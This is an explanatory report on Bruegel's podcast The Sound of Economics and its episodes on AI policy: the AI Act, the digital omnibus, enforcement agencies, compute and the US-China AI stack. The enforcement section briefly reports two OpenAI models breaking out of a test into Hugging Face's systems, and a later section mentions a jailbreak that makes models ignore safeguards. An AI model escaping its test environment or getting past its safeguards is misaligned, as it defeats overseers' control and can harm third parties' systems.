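# The Sound of Economics: Bruegel's podcast and its coverage of artificial intelligence

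## The podcast, its hosts and its reach in Brussels

*The Sound of Economics* is the weekly podcast of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels that studies European and global economic policy. A host talks for about 45 minutes with Bruegel's researchers and outside guests, usually about something the EU institutions are dealing with, such as the next EU budget or trade with China. Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up several times a year, in episodes on the EU's AI rules, chips and computing power, China, and jobs.

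Two French economists, Jean Pisani-Ferry and Nicolas Véron, founded Bruegel in 2005. According to *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a study from the French government's planning office, its standing in the EU institutions grew with the eurozone crisis a few years later. Blum puts its budget at €7.8 million a year, against €6.2 million for the Centre for European Policy Studies, which has worked in Brussels since 1983. About 70 percent of Bruegel's money comes from its member governments, companies and institutions, which pay a regular fee that they cannot tie to a particular project. In a brochure for prospective members, Bruegel (2024) put the governments' share of revenue at 32.20 percent and the companies' share at 32.26 percent. As of May 2026, Ukraine was the newest government member.

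Bruegel had a podcast by 2017. The notes to a November 2026 episode on France link to a 2017 conversation with Bryn Watkins, an earlier presenter. The audio feed of *The Sound of Economics* lists 377 episodes and has a playlist called "Giuseppe's picks", presumably chosen by another former presenter.

Rebecca Christie now anchors the series. She also writes for Bruegel, much of it on public debt and capital markets, and the reading lists for her episodes often include her own work. The list for a July 2026 episode on common European debt includes her 2022 post on whether debt that does not trade is really marketable, and the list for an episode on insecure work includes a paper on pensions for the self-employed that she wrote with two colleagues.

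The podcast has a monthly series on China called ZhōngHuá Mundus, which is also the name of a Bruegel newsletter. Yuyun Zhan presents it with Alicia García-Herrero, a senior fellow at Bruegel who writes on China's economy and its AI policy. García-Herrero's own papers are on the reading lists of three of the six China episodes that Bruegel published between March and September 2026.

### How an episode is made

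Many episodes start from a paper, and the papers start from Bruegel's research programme. Bruegel's researchers, called fellows, pick each year's topics partly from conversations with its members. The director then proposes the programme, and the board has to approve it (Bruegel, 2025). The 2025 programme listed "Europe's digital challenge" as one topic, with more weight than before on European autonomy (Bruegel, 2025).

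On 8 July 2026, Bruegel published an episode on the AI rivalry between the United States and China. García-Herrero and Bertin Martens, a colleague at Bruegel, had already written two papers on the subject. One was about Europe's shortage of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The other, *Stack battles* (García-Herrero and Martens, 2026), dated 22 June, was about the AI stack, the layers an AI service depends on, from energy and chips up to models and applications. The subject also made the news in June, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*).

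Zhan and García-Herrero hosted the 43-minute episode. Martens joined as co-author of the papers, and Paul Triolo, an outside specialist in Chinese technology policy, was the fourth speaker. The episode notes, Bruegel's *The battle for the AI stack* (2026), list the guests and the questions and link to the two papers. Two of the four speakers had written both papers, and Triolo was the only one who came to their argument from outside. The notes leave out the answers, so they do not show whether he disagreed.

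Other reading lists are wider. For the 30 September episode on China's governance of AI, Bruegel linked eight texts, five of which the guest, Kristy Loke, wrote or co-wrote.

Events, books and official forecasts can also prompt episodes. On 2 March 2026, Christie discussed the US and Israeli strikes on Iran with three Bruegel researchers, and the episode notes link to a short Bruegel comment on energy markets from the same day. After the Hungarian election in April, Bruegel published a comment on the 13th and an episode on the 14th.

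The 30 episodes of *The Sound of Economics* from 2 March to 30 September 2026 average just under 46 minutes, according to the running times listed on Deezer. The China episodes are shorter, averaging about 40 minutes, compared with 47 for Christie's episodes. The shortest, at 31 minutes, was a first assessment of China's new five-year plan.

The longest episode, at 63 minutes, was broadcast live. Bruegel broadcasts live video episodes several times a year, including one for the State of the Union address, in which the president of the European Commission sets out her priorities to the European Parliament each September. Ursula von der Leyen gave the 2026 speech in Strasbourg on 16 September. The next day Christie went through it live with three guests, all from Bruegel: its director, Jeromin Zettelmeyer, its deputy director, Simone Tagliapietra, and Elina Ribakova, a non-resident fellow.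 The notes list energy, China, defence, the single market and von der Leyen's idea of an "associate" EU membership for Canada as topics, but not AI. Bruegel also released an episode on the 2023 address, on 13 September of that year.

### How much of it is about AI

Bruegel published 39 episodes between 2 March and 2 December 2026. Five of them, or 13 percent, had AI as a main subject. An episode counted if AI appeared as a topic of the conversation in its title, subtitle or notes. Starting the count on 7 January gives six out of 47, also 13 percent.

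| Date in 2026 | Subject of the episode | Place of AI in it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Simplifying the EU's digital rules | In the title, together with data |
| 17 June | The economy of the future, with three young Bruegel researchers | One of three themes, beside demography and China |
| 8 July | US-China competition over the AI stack | The whole episode |
| 22 July | Insecure work | In the subtitle, and one sentence of the notes |
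| 30 September | China's governance of AI | The whole episode |
| 2 December | Technology policy in Europe | One question among several, and several of the linked papers |

This criterion is broad enough to include the episode on insecure work, where AI is a minor topic, but it excludes the 24 September episode on financial stability, whose notes mention AI only as one of the risks the speakers touched on. Only two of the 39 episodes, about 5 percent, are about AI from beginning to end. These are the episodes of 8 July and 30 September, both from ZhōngHuá Mundus. A listener who followed only Christie's episodes from March onwards would have heard AI discussed as one part of a conversation about work, demography or regulation.

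### Access, audience and effect

At least six of the 39 episodes since March had a serving official as a guest. Valdis Dombrovskis, a European commissioner, discussed simplifying EU rules in May. The others were Montenegro's energy minister, a deputy governor of the Bank of France, the president of the Dutch central bank, the director-general in charge of the Commission's enlargement negotiations, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament. Only Lagodinsky, the guest on 2 December, appeared in one of the AI episodes in the table.

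The guest list is better evidence that people were willing to talk than that they were willing to listen. The Commission had published its plan for a simpler rulebook on 28 April, two weeks before Dombrovskis's episode, so he had a finished text to explain. The episode notes link to that plan and to a Bruegel paper on the same subject. He may well have learned something from the conversation, but his visit mainly shows that he thought the podcast was a good place to make his case.

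The size of the podcast's audience is harder to estimate. Audioboom, which hosts *The Sound of Economics*, measures downloads for Bruegel, but the podcast's entry in the Podnews directory gives no total. In early December 2026, its Apple Podcasts page showed 17 ratings, averaging 4.5 out of 5. Few listeners rate podcasts, and Apple shows ratings separately for each country, so the number of ratings is a poor measure of audience size, though it gives no sign of a mass audience.

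Bruegel's *Review Task Force Report 2025* (2025) found that the podcast's main users are in the United States, as are most visitors to Bruegel's website. Bruegel's members appoint a committee every three years to carry out this outside review of the think tank. The latest committee's co-chairs were Gertrude Tumpel-Gugerell, a former member of the European Central Bank's executive board, and Jean-Pierre Landau, a former deputy governor of the Bank of France.

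The committee also surveyed Bruegel's contacts and received 164 responses, 22 of them from policymakers. Respondents could tick all the ways they deal with Bruegel, and 42 ticked the podcast, compared with 132 for publications. When asked which content they find most useful, 29 ticked the podcast, compared with 138 for policy papers, 111 for detailed research papers and 79 for short commentary. Fewer ticked social media (11) or informal advice to officials (20), though few people outside government would have reason to value that advice. The committee warned that the sample does not represent Bruegel's wider audience. People on a think tank's contact list are presumably mainly readers of papers, so the survey may understate how much the podcast matters to people who know Bruegel only through it.

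Even so, a few dozen regular listeners in the right departments of the Commission could matter more to EU policy than thousands in Washington, and download totals and star ratings would not show whether the podcast has them. The committee found a similar measurement problem with Bruegel's outreach as a whole. It called reaching policymakers "much more difficult to quantify" and wrote that Bruegel's communications team still had to explore which media reach them best.

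Neither the committee nor Blum gives an example of an official document that cites an episode, or of a proposal that officials took up after hearing it on the podcast. Either would be evidence that the podcast has an effect. The episode citations in the 2026 notes are Bruegel's own. For example, the notes of 2 December list a March episode on company law as related research.

Any effect the podcast has on policy would be hard to detect, because the ideas in an episode have usually already appeared in a Bruegel paper, and an official who adopts one will cite the paper. For example, the notes for the 20 May episode on the future of money describe a new Bruegel paper that proposes letting issuers of stablecoins, privately issued digital money that tracks a currency, pay interest and have access to central bank reserves. Bruegel had prepared that paper for a meeting of EU finance ministers on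 22 and 23 May. If the ministers ever act on the proposal, the paper is far more likely to be the cause than the podcast.

In 2025 two Bruegel economists, Fiona Scott Morton and Reinhilde Veugelers, proposed in a paper a Europe-wide form of incorporation for start-ups. The Commission published its own version, "EU Inc.", on 18 March 2026, and both economists discussed it on the podcast a week later. By 2 December the notes to Christie's episode on technology included the question of why the current proposal "isn't" going in the right direction. The podcast and the paper may have drawn attention to the idea, but people at Bruegel had evidently not got the design they wanted.

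The evidence for Bruegel's influence as an institution is stronger, although most of it is opinion. In the committee's survey, 78 percent of the policymakers who answered said that Bruegel's proposals have influenced, or can influence, policymakers at EU level. They numbered about twenty and were already in touch with Bruegel, and the wording did not separate actual from potential influence. Blum considers a think tank's influence hard to measure and suggests contact with decision-makers as a more measurable sign. Björn Seibert, chief of staff to the Commission president, met members of think tanks frequently during the last term and brought them together ahead of State of the Union addresses. Blum does not name the participants. Those meetings took place while the speech could still change, whereas Bruegel's live episode went out the day after von der Leyen had delivered it.

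### Criticism of the corporate funding

If Bruegel's influence runs mostly through its papers and contacts, who pays for them matters to the podcast too. Its funders include technology companies with a direct interest in EU digital law. *Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms*, an undated list from the Brussels lobbyists' association AALEP, links Bruegel with Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Huawei and Vodafone. *lobby network top 20*, from the German campaign group LobbyControl, includes Bruegel in the network of the 20 largest digital companies. Using the think tanks' reports for 2024, Blum names Bruegel as one of four that deal with digital issues and receive sums in the tens of thousands of euros from companies such as Huawei and Shein. Blum estimates that Google contributes around €1 million a year across some twenty Brussels think tanks, at least as much as all French funders together.

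Campaigners object to the influence and access that they say companies gain by funding think tanks such as Bruegel. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Thinking allowed?* (2016) quoted Bruegel's offer to prospective members, which promised contact with "policymakers at every governance level". It argued that companies that pay a think tank can help choose what it studies, then meet officials through an organisation that appears neutral. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) added that technology companies and think tanks often failed to declare their ties in the EU's transparency register. That report examined other think tanks individually, including the Centre for European Reform and the Center for Data Innovation, but not Bruegel.

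Secrecy is the least justified criticism of Bruegel. Under the rules in Bruegel's *Transparency*, every corporate member pays the same €50,000 a year, and no single member may supply more than 5 percent of the budget. The annual accounts show what each contributor paid. Independent auditors check the accounts, and member states can conduct their own audits. Researchers publicly declare their outside interests each year. Blum's ranking of 20 think tanks by diversity of funding puts Bruegel first, with 60 funders of five types.

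These rules protect Bruegel well against any one company, but less well against an industry whose members want the same thing. A fee of €50,000 is about 0.6 percent of a €7.8 million budget, and Bruegel could lose it without much difficulty. If all six companies on AALEP's list were paying members, they would together supply €300,000, or nearly 4 percent, and the 5 percent ceiling applies only to each member individually.

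In its profile on the World Economic Forum's *Bruegel* page, Bruegel says its daily work goes on "at arm's length from members' interests". Members may still have some influence over the choice of subjects, since the fellows talk to them before settling the research programme. Blum finds no strict causal link between funding and research in Brussels, but thinks funding can have a "framing effect" on what think tanks study when their governance is poor. The 2025 review committee concluded that Bruegel had kept its independence. It also noted that revenue had grown by nearly 23 percent over the review period, mainly from corporate money, and asked Bruegel to stay vigilant about its exposure to private funders. In the committee's survey, 27 percent of respondents saw Bruegel as pro-business and 68 percent as neutral.

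Bruegel's publications on digital policy do not look like the work of a captured institution. Mario Mariniello, a guest on the episode of 2 December, has argued in a Bruegel policy brief for an EU authority to enforce digital law, which the large platforms would be unlikely to want. In late 2025 he also warned that the digital omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws, could raise risks without raising growth. Martens wrote for Bruegel a few weeks later that Europe needed more than the omnibus to make its digital services competitive, and it is hard to find a house line in the two men's work.

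Bruegel discloses at least some outside support for the podcast in the episode notes. The European Climate Foundation supported the 8 April episode on electric cars, though according to the notes the authors alone are responsible for the views in it. The notes to the five AI episodes since March name no sponsor, so Bruegel presumably paid for them from its general budget, which includes the technology companies' membership fees.

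## Episodes on the AI Act and EU digital rules

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices. High-risk systems, which include safety components of products and systems for hiring, education or critical infrastructure, must meet detailed requirements. Chatbots must identify themselves as machines, and deepfakes need a label. Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must keep records of how they train a model, comply with EU copyright law and, for the most advanced models, assess and reduce systemic risks such as large-scale accidents. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, some of which the digital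 omnibus has postponed. The AI part of the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
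| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the deadline for older systems to mark AI-made content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products (originally August 2027) |

Companies that ignore the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

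### The first episodes on the AI Act

Bruegel's podcast discussed AI policy before the EU had an AI law. Nicholas Barrett and Guntram Wolff, then Bruegel's director, interviewed Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, at its headquarters. The notes to *Interviewing Magrethe Vestager on how competition policy helps “small” people* include the questions of whether AI will widen the gap between big and small companies and whether ordinary Europeans gain anything from having European tech giants. Vestager took up that post in December 2019 and Wolff left Bruegel in 2022, so the interview took place between those dates, when the AI Act was at most a proposal.

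The text of the AI Act was ready by 6 March 2024, a week before the European Parliament approved it. Christie's guests on 6 March were Martens and Werner Stengg, an expert in Vestager's cabinet. According to Bruegel's *The complexities of AI regulation* (2024), they discussed the law's goals and likely effectiveness, along with data use, copyright, antitrust and global competitiveness. Martens gave his own view in an analysis Bruegel published the next day.

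His main doubt was about the EU's choice of product-safety law. Such rules suit a lift or a toy, because the manufacturer knows what people will use it for and can test it for that use. A general-purpose model has an almost unlimited range of uses, so nobody can assess all the risks beforehand. Legislators tried to solve this by including a general obligation to avoid harm to fundamental rights. Martens (2024), in *The European Union AI Act*, reported that one of the law's architects in the Parliament thought this mixture of product safety and fundamental rights unsuited to AI models. He also expected it to be hard to tell developers, deployers and users apart once companies combined models with their existing online services.

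In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Bruegel newsletter item, Martens described the Act as the start of a long regulatory process, in which the Commission's later guidelines would determine whether the law encouraged trustworthy AI or smothered innovation. He was right to worry about the later steps. According to the preamble to the 2026 amending regulation, late technical standards and late preparations by national governments made the compliance burden heavier than legislators had expected.

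In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier*, from October 2024, Martens (2024) asked the EU to end the uncertainty about the Act as quickly as possible and to make it easier for European AI start-ups to work with big technology companies. He also wants looser data rules. *The Economics of GenAI & Copyright*, an interview on another podcast, AI lab, covers his working paper on the economic case for less copyright protection of both the material used to train generative AI and the models' output.

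### The Digital Markets Act and US pressure

On 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Christie spoke to Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, and Fiona Scott Morton. Bruegel's *The EU vs. Big Tech* (2025) lists the Digital Markets Act, enforcement of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and data sovereignty among the topics they discussed. The episode's subtitle mentions AI, but the notes are mostly about large platforms and include no reading list.

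The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies with an entrenched position in services such as search, social networks and app stores. Only the Commission can penalise them, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations. Six of the seven gatekeepers are American, according to a brief from the IAI, an international affairs institute in Rome. The rules apply equally to companies of any nationality, but the US government treats enforcement against American companies as a trade matter.

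The Commission imposed the first fines in April 2025, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, and the podcast covered them in an episode that month. In a short piece on the fines, Mariniello argued that softer enforcement would weaken competition in Europe and leave the EU subordinate to the United States. A fine deters a company only if it at least cancels out the profit from breaking the law, and he thinks fines rarely do, because the law caps them. He also considered what the Commission should do if it wanted to minimise trade retaliation as well, and a simplified game-theory model suggested raising the fines. A simplified model is limited support for that conclusion, but the Commission had plenty of room below the cap, since each fine was well under 1 percent of the company's annual turnover.

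### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Christie discussed it with Mariniello and Martens on 7 January 2026. They talked about how far to cut back the AI Act, whose high-risk rules still did not apply almost two years after the conversation with Stengg. Bruegel's *AI, data and Europe’s quest to simplify* lists questions about how companies should manage data, the kind of innovation that policy can encourage, and what the changes mean for citizens, particularly speakers of minority languages. The reading list has an earlier episode on the digital euro, two papers by Mariniello and one by Martens. The three papers were written within a month of one another.

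The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only once technical standards or other support tools were available. Its proposal's other changes included lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies and an end to companies' own obligation to make sure their staff understand AI, according to a Council of the EU document. Governments and the Parliament set fixed dates instead, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, and added the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. They also kept a weaker duty on AI training, so companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI. In May 2026, the Parliament was still working on the other half of the package, which covers data use and data protection.

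Mariniello had warned of risks to fundamental rights, and in a second November paper he asked the Commission to state openly who would gain and who would lose from its digital reforms. In Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), he wrote that weaker rights for people who use AI were unlikely to close the gap between the European and US technology markets. Critics who think the Act too strict were also disappointed. One such critique, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained time. Most of the high-risk requirements remain but will apply later than planned.

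Martens and Mariniello disagree about the rules' economic effects. Martens argues in his papers that uncertain obligations and copyright restrictions hold companies back, while Mariniello thinks that cutting users' protection would bring little growth. They are closer on the checks companies must carry out before releasing a system. In a June 2026 policy brief, *The right balance*, Mariniello agreed that the EU should lighten those checks, but he wanted something in exchange.

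Mariniello argues that the Act concentrates on assessing risks before a system reaches the market, whereas much of the harm comes from how people use it afterwards. According to the summaries on Bruegel's *Mario Mariniello* page, he would accept a lower burden before release in return for closer monitoring after it, judicial review, and liability, which would require companies to compensate the people they harm. In September he argued similarly for more supervision and liability.

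Companies usually object that liability discourages innovation, and they described the Commission's proposed AI liability law as more red tape. The Commission withdrew the proposal. CEPS (2025) calls the innovation argument a myth, because an AI company already faces 27 national liability regimes and a single European one would be simpler. Zenner and a co-author, who also consider the withdrawal a mistake, expect clear rules to turn an uncertain risk into one that insurers can price. Simplicity is a good argument for a single law, but that law could still be stricter than many of the national ones it replaced. Mariniello's bargain is also politically weak. The omnibus has already given companies more time and lighter paperwork, so they have little reason to accept the liability law he wants in return.

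### Enforcement

Christie's guests on 2 December 2026 were Lagodinsky, Mariniello and Maria Koomen, an independent policy analyst. The questions in Bruegel's notes include whether Europe really has too much regulation and whether cloud data and AI need tougher enforcement of EU rules. Six of the eight linked texts are about enforcement, liability or repairing the AI rules, including an article by Lagodinsky and a co-author on liability for harm from conversations with AI. All three guests had published arguments for stronger enforcement or liability. Martens was not on the programme, and neither was anyone likely to argue, as Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* does, that the EU legislates too much because it has so little money to spend, and that qualified AI inspectors are hard to find.

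The European Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four months by then. It said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "technical compliance dialogues" with companies would remain its first tool. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National governments were further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same article reports that in July two OpenAI models broke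 out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post.

#### Incident reporting

On 9 November 2026, Mariniello published his proposal for a global agreement on incident reporting. Governments often lack reliable information about AI failures, and he wants Europe to lead in setting a "common floor" for sharing it. The AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but an agreement could include countries without such a law.

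Participants at a 2025 round table organised by The Future Society (2026), a non-profit group, identified several obstacles, including inconsistent definitions of an incident and weak incentives to disclose one. Governments could address the inconsistent definitions by adopting the 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The weak incentives are harder to address, especially if companies face penalties for what they reveal. Securing US participation is the biggest difficulty. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had acknowledged US opposition to international AI regulation. An agreement without the United States would leave out the home government of the companies with the strongest models.

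#### A separate enforcement authority

In March 2026 Mariniello discussed two dangers of having the Commission enforce digital law while it negotiates over trade. It may go easy on US companies for fear of tariffs, or penalise them unfairly to please European protectionists. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) gives two examples of the Commission giving way. It suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 and removed sovereignty requirements from a cloud certification scheme in 2024. Mariniello concedes that there is no evidence yet of the Commission enforcing the newer digital laws wrongly, since it had taken only three infringement decisions under them. He relies instead on research from other fields, such as Lambert's 2019 finding that US regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to act against banks that lobbied them.

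A small game-theory model illustrates why independence might help. When the EU enforces its rules against a US company, the EU gains a benefit of, say, 2 and the United States suffers a loss of 1. If the United States responds with a tariff, the resulting trade war costs each side 3, which is more than the EU's benefit from enforcement.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
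| EU enforces | EU −1, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −3, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

The EU does better by enforcing and the United States does better without a tariff, whatever the other side does, so the result is enforcement and no tariff. That changes if the United States can credibly commit to answering enforcement with a tariff every time. The EU then gets −1 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't enforce. An independent agency would take that choice away from EU politicians. The United States would know that the agency was going to enforce the rules, and a tariff would only reduce its own result from −1 to −4.

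The argument holds only if Washington has nobody to pressure. But under Mariniello's plan, the Commission could still decide which platforms the agency supervises, and EU legislators could still change the law. Independence does not prevent threats either. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over Ofcom's investigation of X, even though the British government does not control the regulator. Mariniello considers that threat empty, because a tariff would have been self-defeating.

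He recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. The agency would investigate and fine the largest platforms itself. It would have 200 to 250 staff for 21 platforms and search engines, and would take three or four years to set up. He argues that the Digital Markets Act should stay with the Commission because it overlaps so much with competition policy. He thinks the AI Act should also stay there for now, because its rules are still changing and the Commission needs its experts to help write them. Martens is among the colleagues he thanks for comments.

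EU case law is the main obstacle. Under the Meroni doctrine, which dates from a 1958 judgment, the Commission may not give an agency broad policy discretion. The Court of Justice relaxed this in 2014 and now allows some discretion within precise limits. Even so, an agency would need a fair amount of discretion to decide whether a platform had done enough about "systemic risks". Mariniello responds that the Commission keeps narrowing that discretion through guidelines and codes of conduct.

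#### Koomen and Zenner's larger agency

Koomen and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, want an agency with a much wider remit. Zenner was a guest on the podcast on 30 April 2024, when he and Martens discussed how EU digital laws fit together. Bruegel's *Do EU tech rules add up?* (2024) linked to a dataset of those laws that he had helped compile. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that the count has reached 171 laws, with 315 EU-level bodies involved in running them. Zenner and Koomen blame weak enforcement on foreign pressure, political bargaining, fragmented responsibilities, a shortage of staff and national governments that protect their own industries. They put the Commission's staffing shortfall for supervising the Digital Markets Act at 76 percent. They also argue that large fines change little by themselves, citing a €2.4 billion penalty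 that Google reportedly earned back in 14 days.

The proposal has three steps. First, a forum of existing regulators would start in 2027 to share information. Second, during the 2028 to 2034 EU budget period, the EU would turn the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff. The new agency would enforce the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and would intervene in some cross-border data cases where national authorities had failed. The third step would be to change the EU treaties.

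Zenner and Koomen present the conversion as easier than creating a new agency and say in their summary that it would need "no standalone legislative proposal", but their own legal section undermines this. An executive agency manages EU programmes and cannot penalise companies, so the EU would need a founding law for the new body and amendments to each digital law it would enforce. The conversion would save on offices and administration, but governments and the Commission would still have to agree to give up powers, and earlier proposals did not get that agreement.

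They also answer Mariniello's point that the AI Act is too unsettled for an outside enforcer, writing that the relevant parts will have applied for two years by 2028. That is a fair reply for general-purpose models, whose rules the omnibus left largely alone, but a weaker one for high-risk AI in products, where the rules start only in August 2028. The Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether enforcement needs a dedicated EU agency.

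## Episodes on chips, computing power and China

The AI Act governs the AI systems that companies sell in Europe, but it can't make an American company sell there. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block its most advanced models for all foreigners, including those living in the United States. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* reports that the company shut the models off worldwide because it couldn't immediately tell users' nationality. The order concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that other models had it too, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

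Maximilian Negele, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about European decline, told Jahangir that he saw two motives: a real security concern and a wish to teach Anthropic a lesson. He and his co-authors had expected such a cut-off in 2029.

The podcast covered the subject on 8 July, in the episode on the AI stack with Martens and Triolo. The topics Bruegel lists include China's progress, the turmoil around Anthropic, and Europe's dependence on the United States for both chips and models. Triolo had earlier discussed similar questions with Zhan and García-Herrero in Bruegel's *Zooming in on the US-China tech rivalry*.

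### The AI stack, layer by layer

Energy is the bottom layer. A megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. According to ECFR's *Tomorrow's market today*, a server full of the newest AI chips would earn about $8,540 in rental revenue per megawatt-hour at Amazon's list prices. Large customers presumably pay less, but even at a quarter of the list price, electricity would cost less than 5 percent of revenue. Europe's power prices are therefore a smaller obstacle than they seem. Grid connections are a bigger one, as *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) argues. One planned German data centre will use as much electricity as 600,000 households but employ only around 120 people, which makes it hard to win support from people who live nearby.

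Nvidia leads in AI chips. García-Herrero and Martens estimate that it accounts for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity, so its average chip is about twice as powerful as the average chip from other companies. Huawei, the strongest Chinese competitor, makes up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them, which takes two to four times as much energy for the same output. Huawei can still sell its chips because US export controls keep Nvidia's best ones out of China and Beijing offers subsidies and cheap energy. Europe has no AI chip designer of global importance.

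García-Herrero and Martens give most of their attention to software. Nvidia's CUDA platform translates developers' code into instructions that Nvidia's chips can run efficiently. Nvidia gives CUDA away and earns margins of 70 to 80 percent on its chips. Developers write for CUDA because most AI chips are Nvidia's, and customers then buy Nvidia's chips because the software already works on them. Amazon, Google and Meta have designed their own chips but still largely depend on this ecosystem.

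Huawei's answer is a rival platform called CANN, which it said in August 2025 it would make open source. It also offers a plug-in that lets its chips run code written in PyTorch, the most popular framework among AI developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designs its models to work with both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. García-Herrero and Martens conclude that China could close the software gap but may not. Their evidence for the remaining problems is uneven. They cite a *Financial Times* article for serious bugs in CANN, but it dates from September 2024, almost a year before Huawei opened the software to outside contributors.

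Europe's weakness is easiest to measure in compute, which companies mostly rent through cloud services. CFG's *Special Compute Zones* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the EU at 5 percent of world AI compute and the United States at nearly 75 percent. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* attributes figures of 5 and 80 percent to the Europe 2031 group. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes 87 percent for the United States, 11 percent for China and about 2 percent for everyone else. These estimates agree on little beyond the order of magnitude.

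Several well-known Europeans, including Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, whom Bruegel interviewed when she was a commissioner, want to raise Europe's share of the world's compute to 15 percent by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). The website AI World expects US compute to grow 15-fold by 2031 and counts European plans for the same growth, which would leave Europe's share unchanged. If Europe has 5 of the world's 100 units of compute today and the other 95 grow 15-fold to 1,425, Europe would need about 250 units to reach 15 percent, or 50 times what it has now. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute who debated Negele, said that a 15 percent share would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany had in 2024.

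China has caught up most in AI models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures support what García-Herrero and Martens wrote in June about China's progress in models. They are weaker evidence about chips and software, because a company can train a good model on Nvidia hardware. They also exclude models that US companies have built but not released.

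Many of Europe's AI start-ups build applications, the top layer, on American models. Kaltheuner's example is Lovable, a coding start-up that relies on Anthropic's models and mainly on Google's cloud, although both suppliers want to enter its market. Even Mistral, which builds its own models, trained its flagship ones on Microsoft's cloud, according to *The Humiliating Lie Behind Europe’s Technological Decline* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026), a blog post about García-Herrero and Martens's paper on the compute gap. Mistral has secured about €830 million for infrastructure and chips, while US technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure.

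### An "Airbus for AI"

One question in the July episode was whether an "Airbus for AI", which would pool compute, capital and expertise across EU member states, could close the gap. The original Airbus was a consortium of France and Germany, which Britain and Spain joined later. Governments financed it, promised in advance to buy aircraft, and paid for research and training. Each country specialised in part of the supply chain, so each had jobs to show its voters. The economist Diane Coyle describes this history in Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* and wants an equivalent for AI.

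The EU's closest equivalent is its programme of AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. Under the rules described in Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?*, the EU pays at most 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating governments must at least match that. If they only match it, private partners must provide the remaining two thirds. The Commission's president announced the wider €50 billion investment drive in Paris, including €20 billion for gigafactories, but the regulation provides up to €4.12 billion of EU money.

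According to Kuiper (2026), in *To compute or not to compute?*, 18 member states have joined the tender for the data centres, nine have stayed out, and the Dutch government prefers to leave the investment to private companies. Airbus began with two governments, whereas this project has 18, and pressure to give each country its own data centre could easily defeat the purpose of pooling resources.

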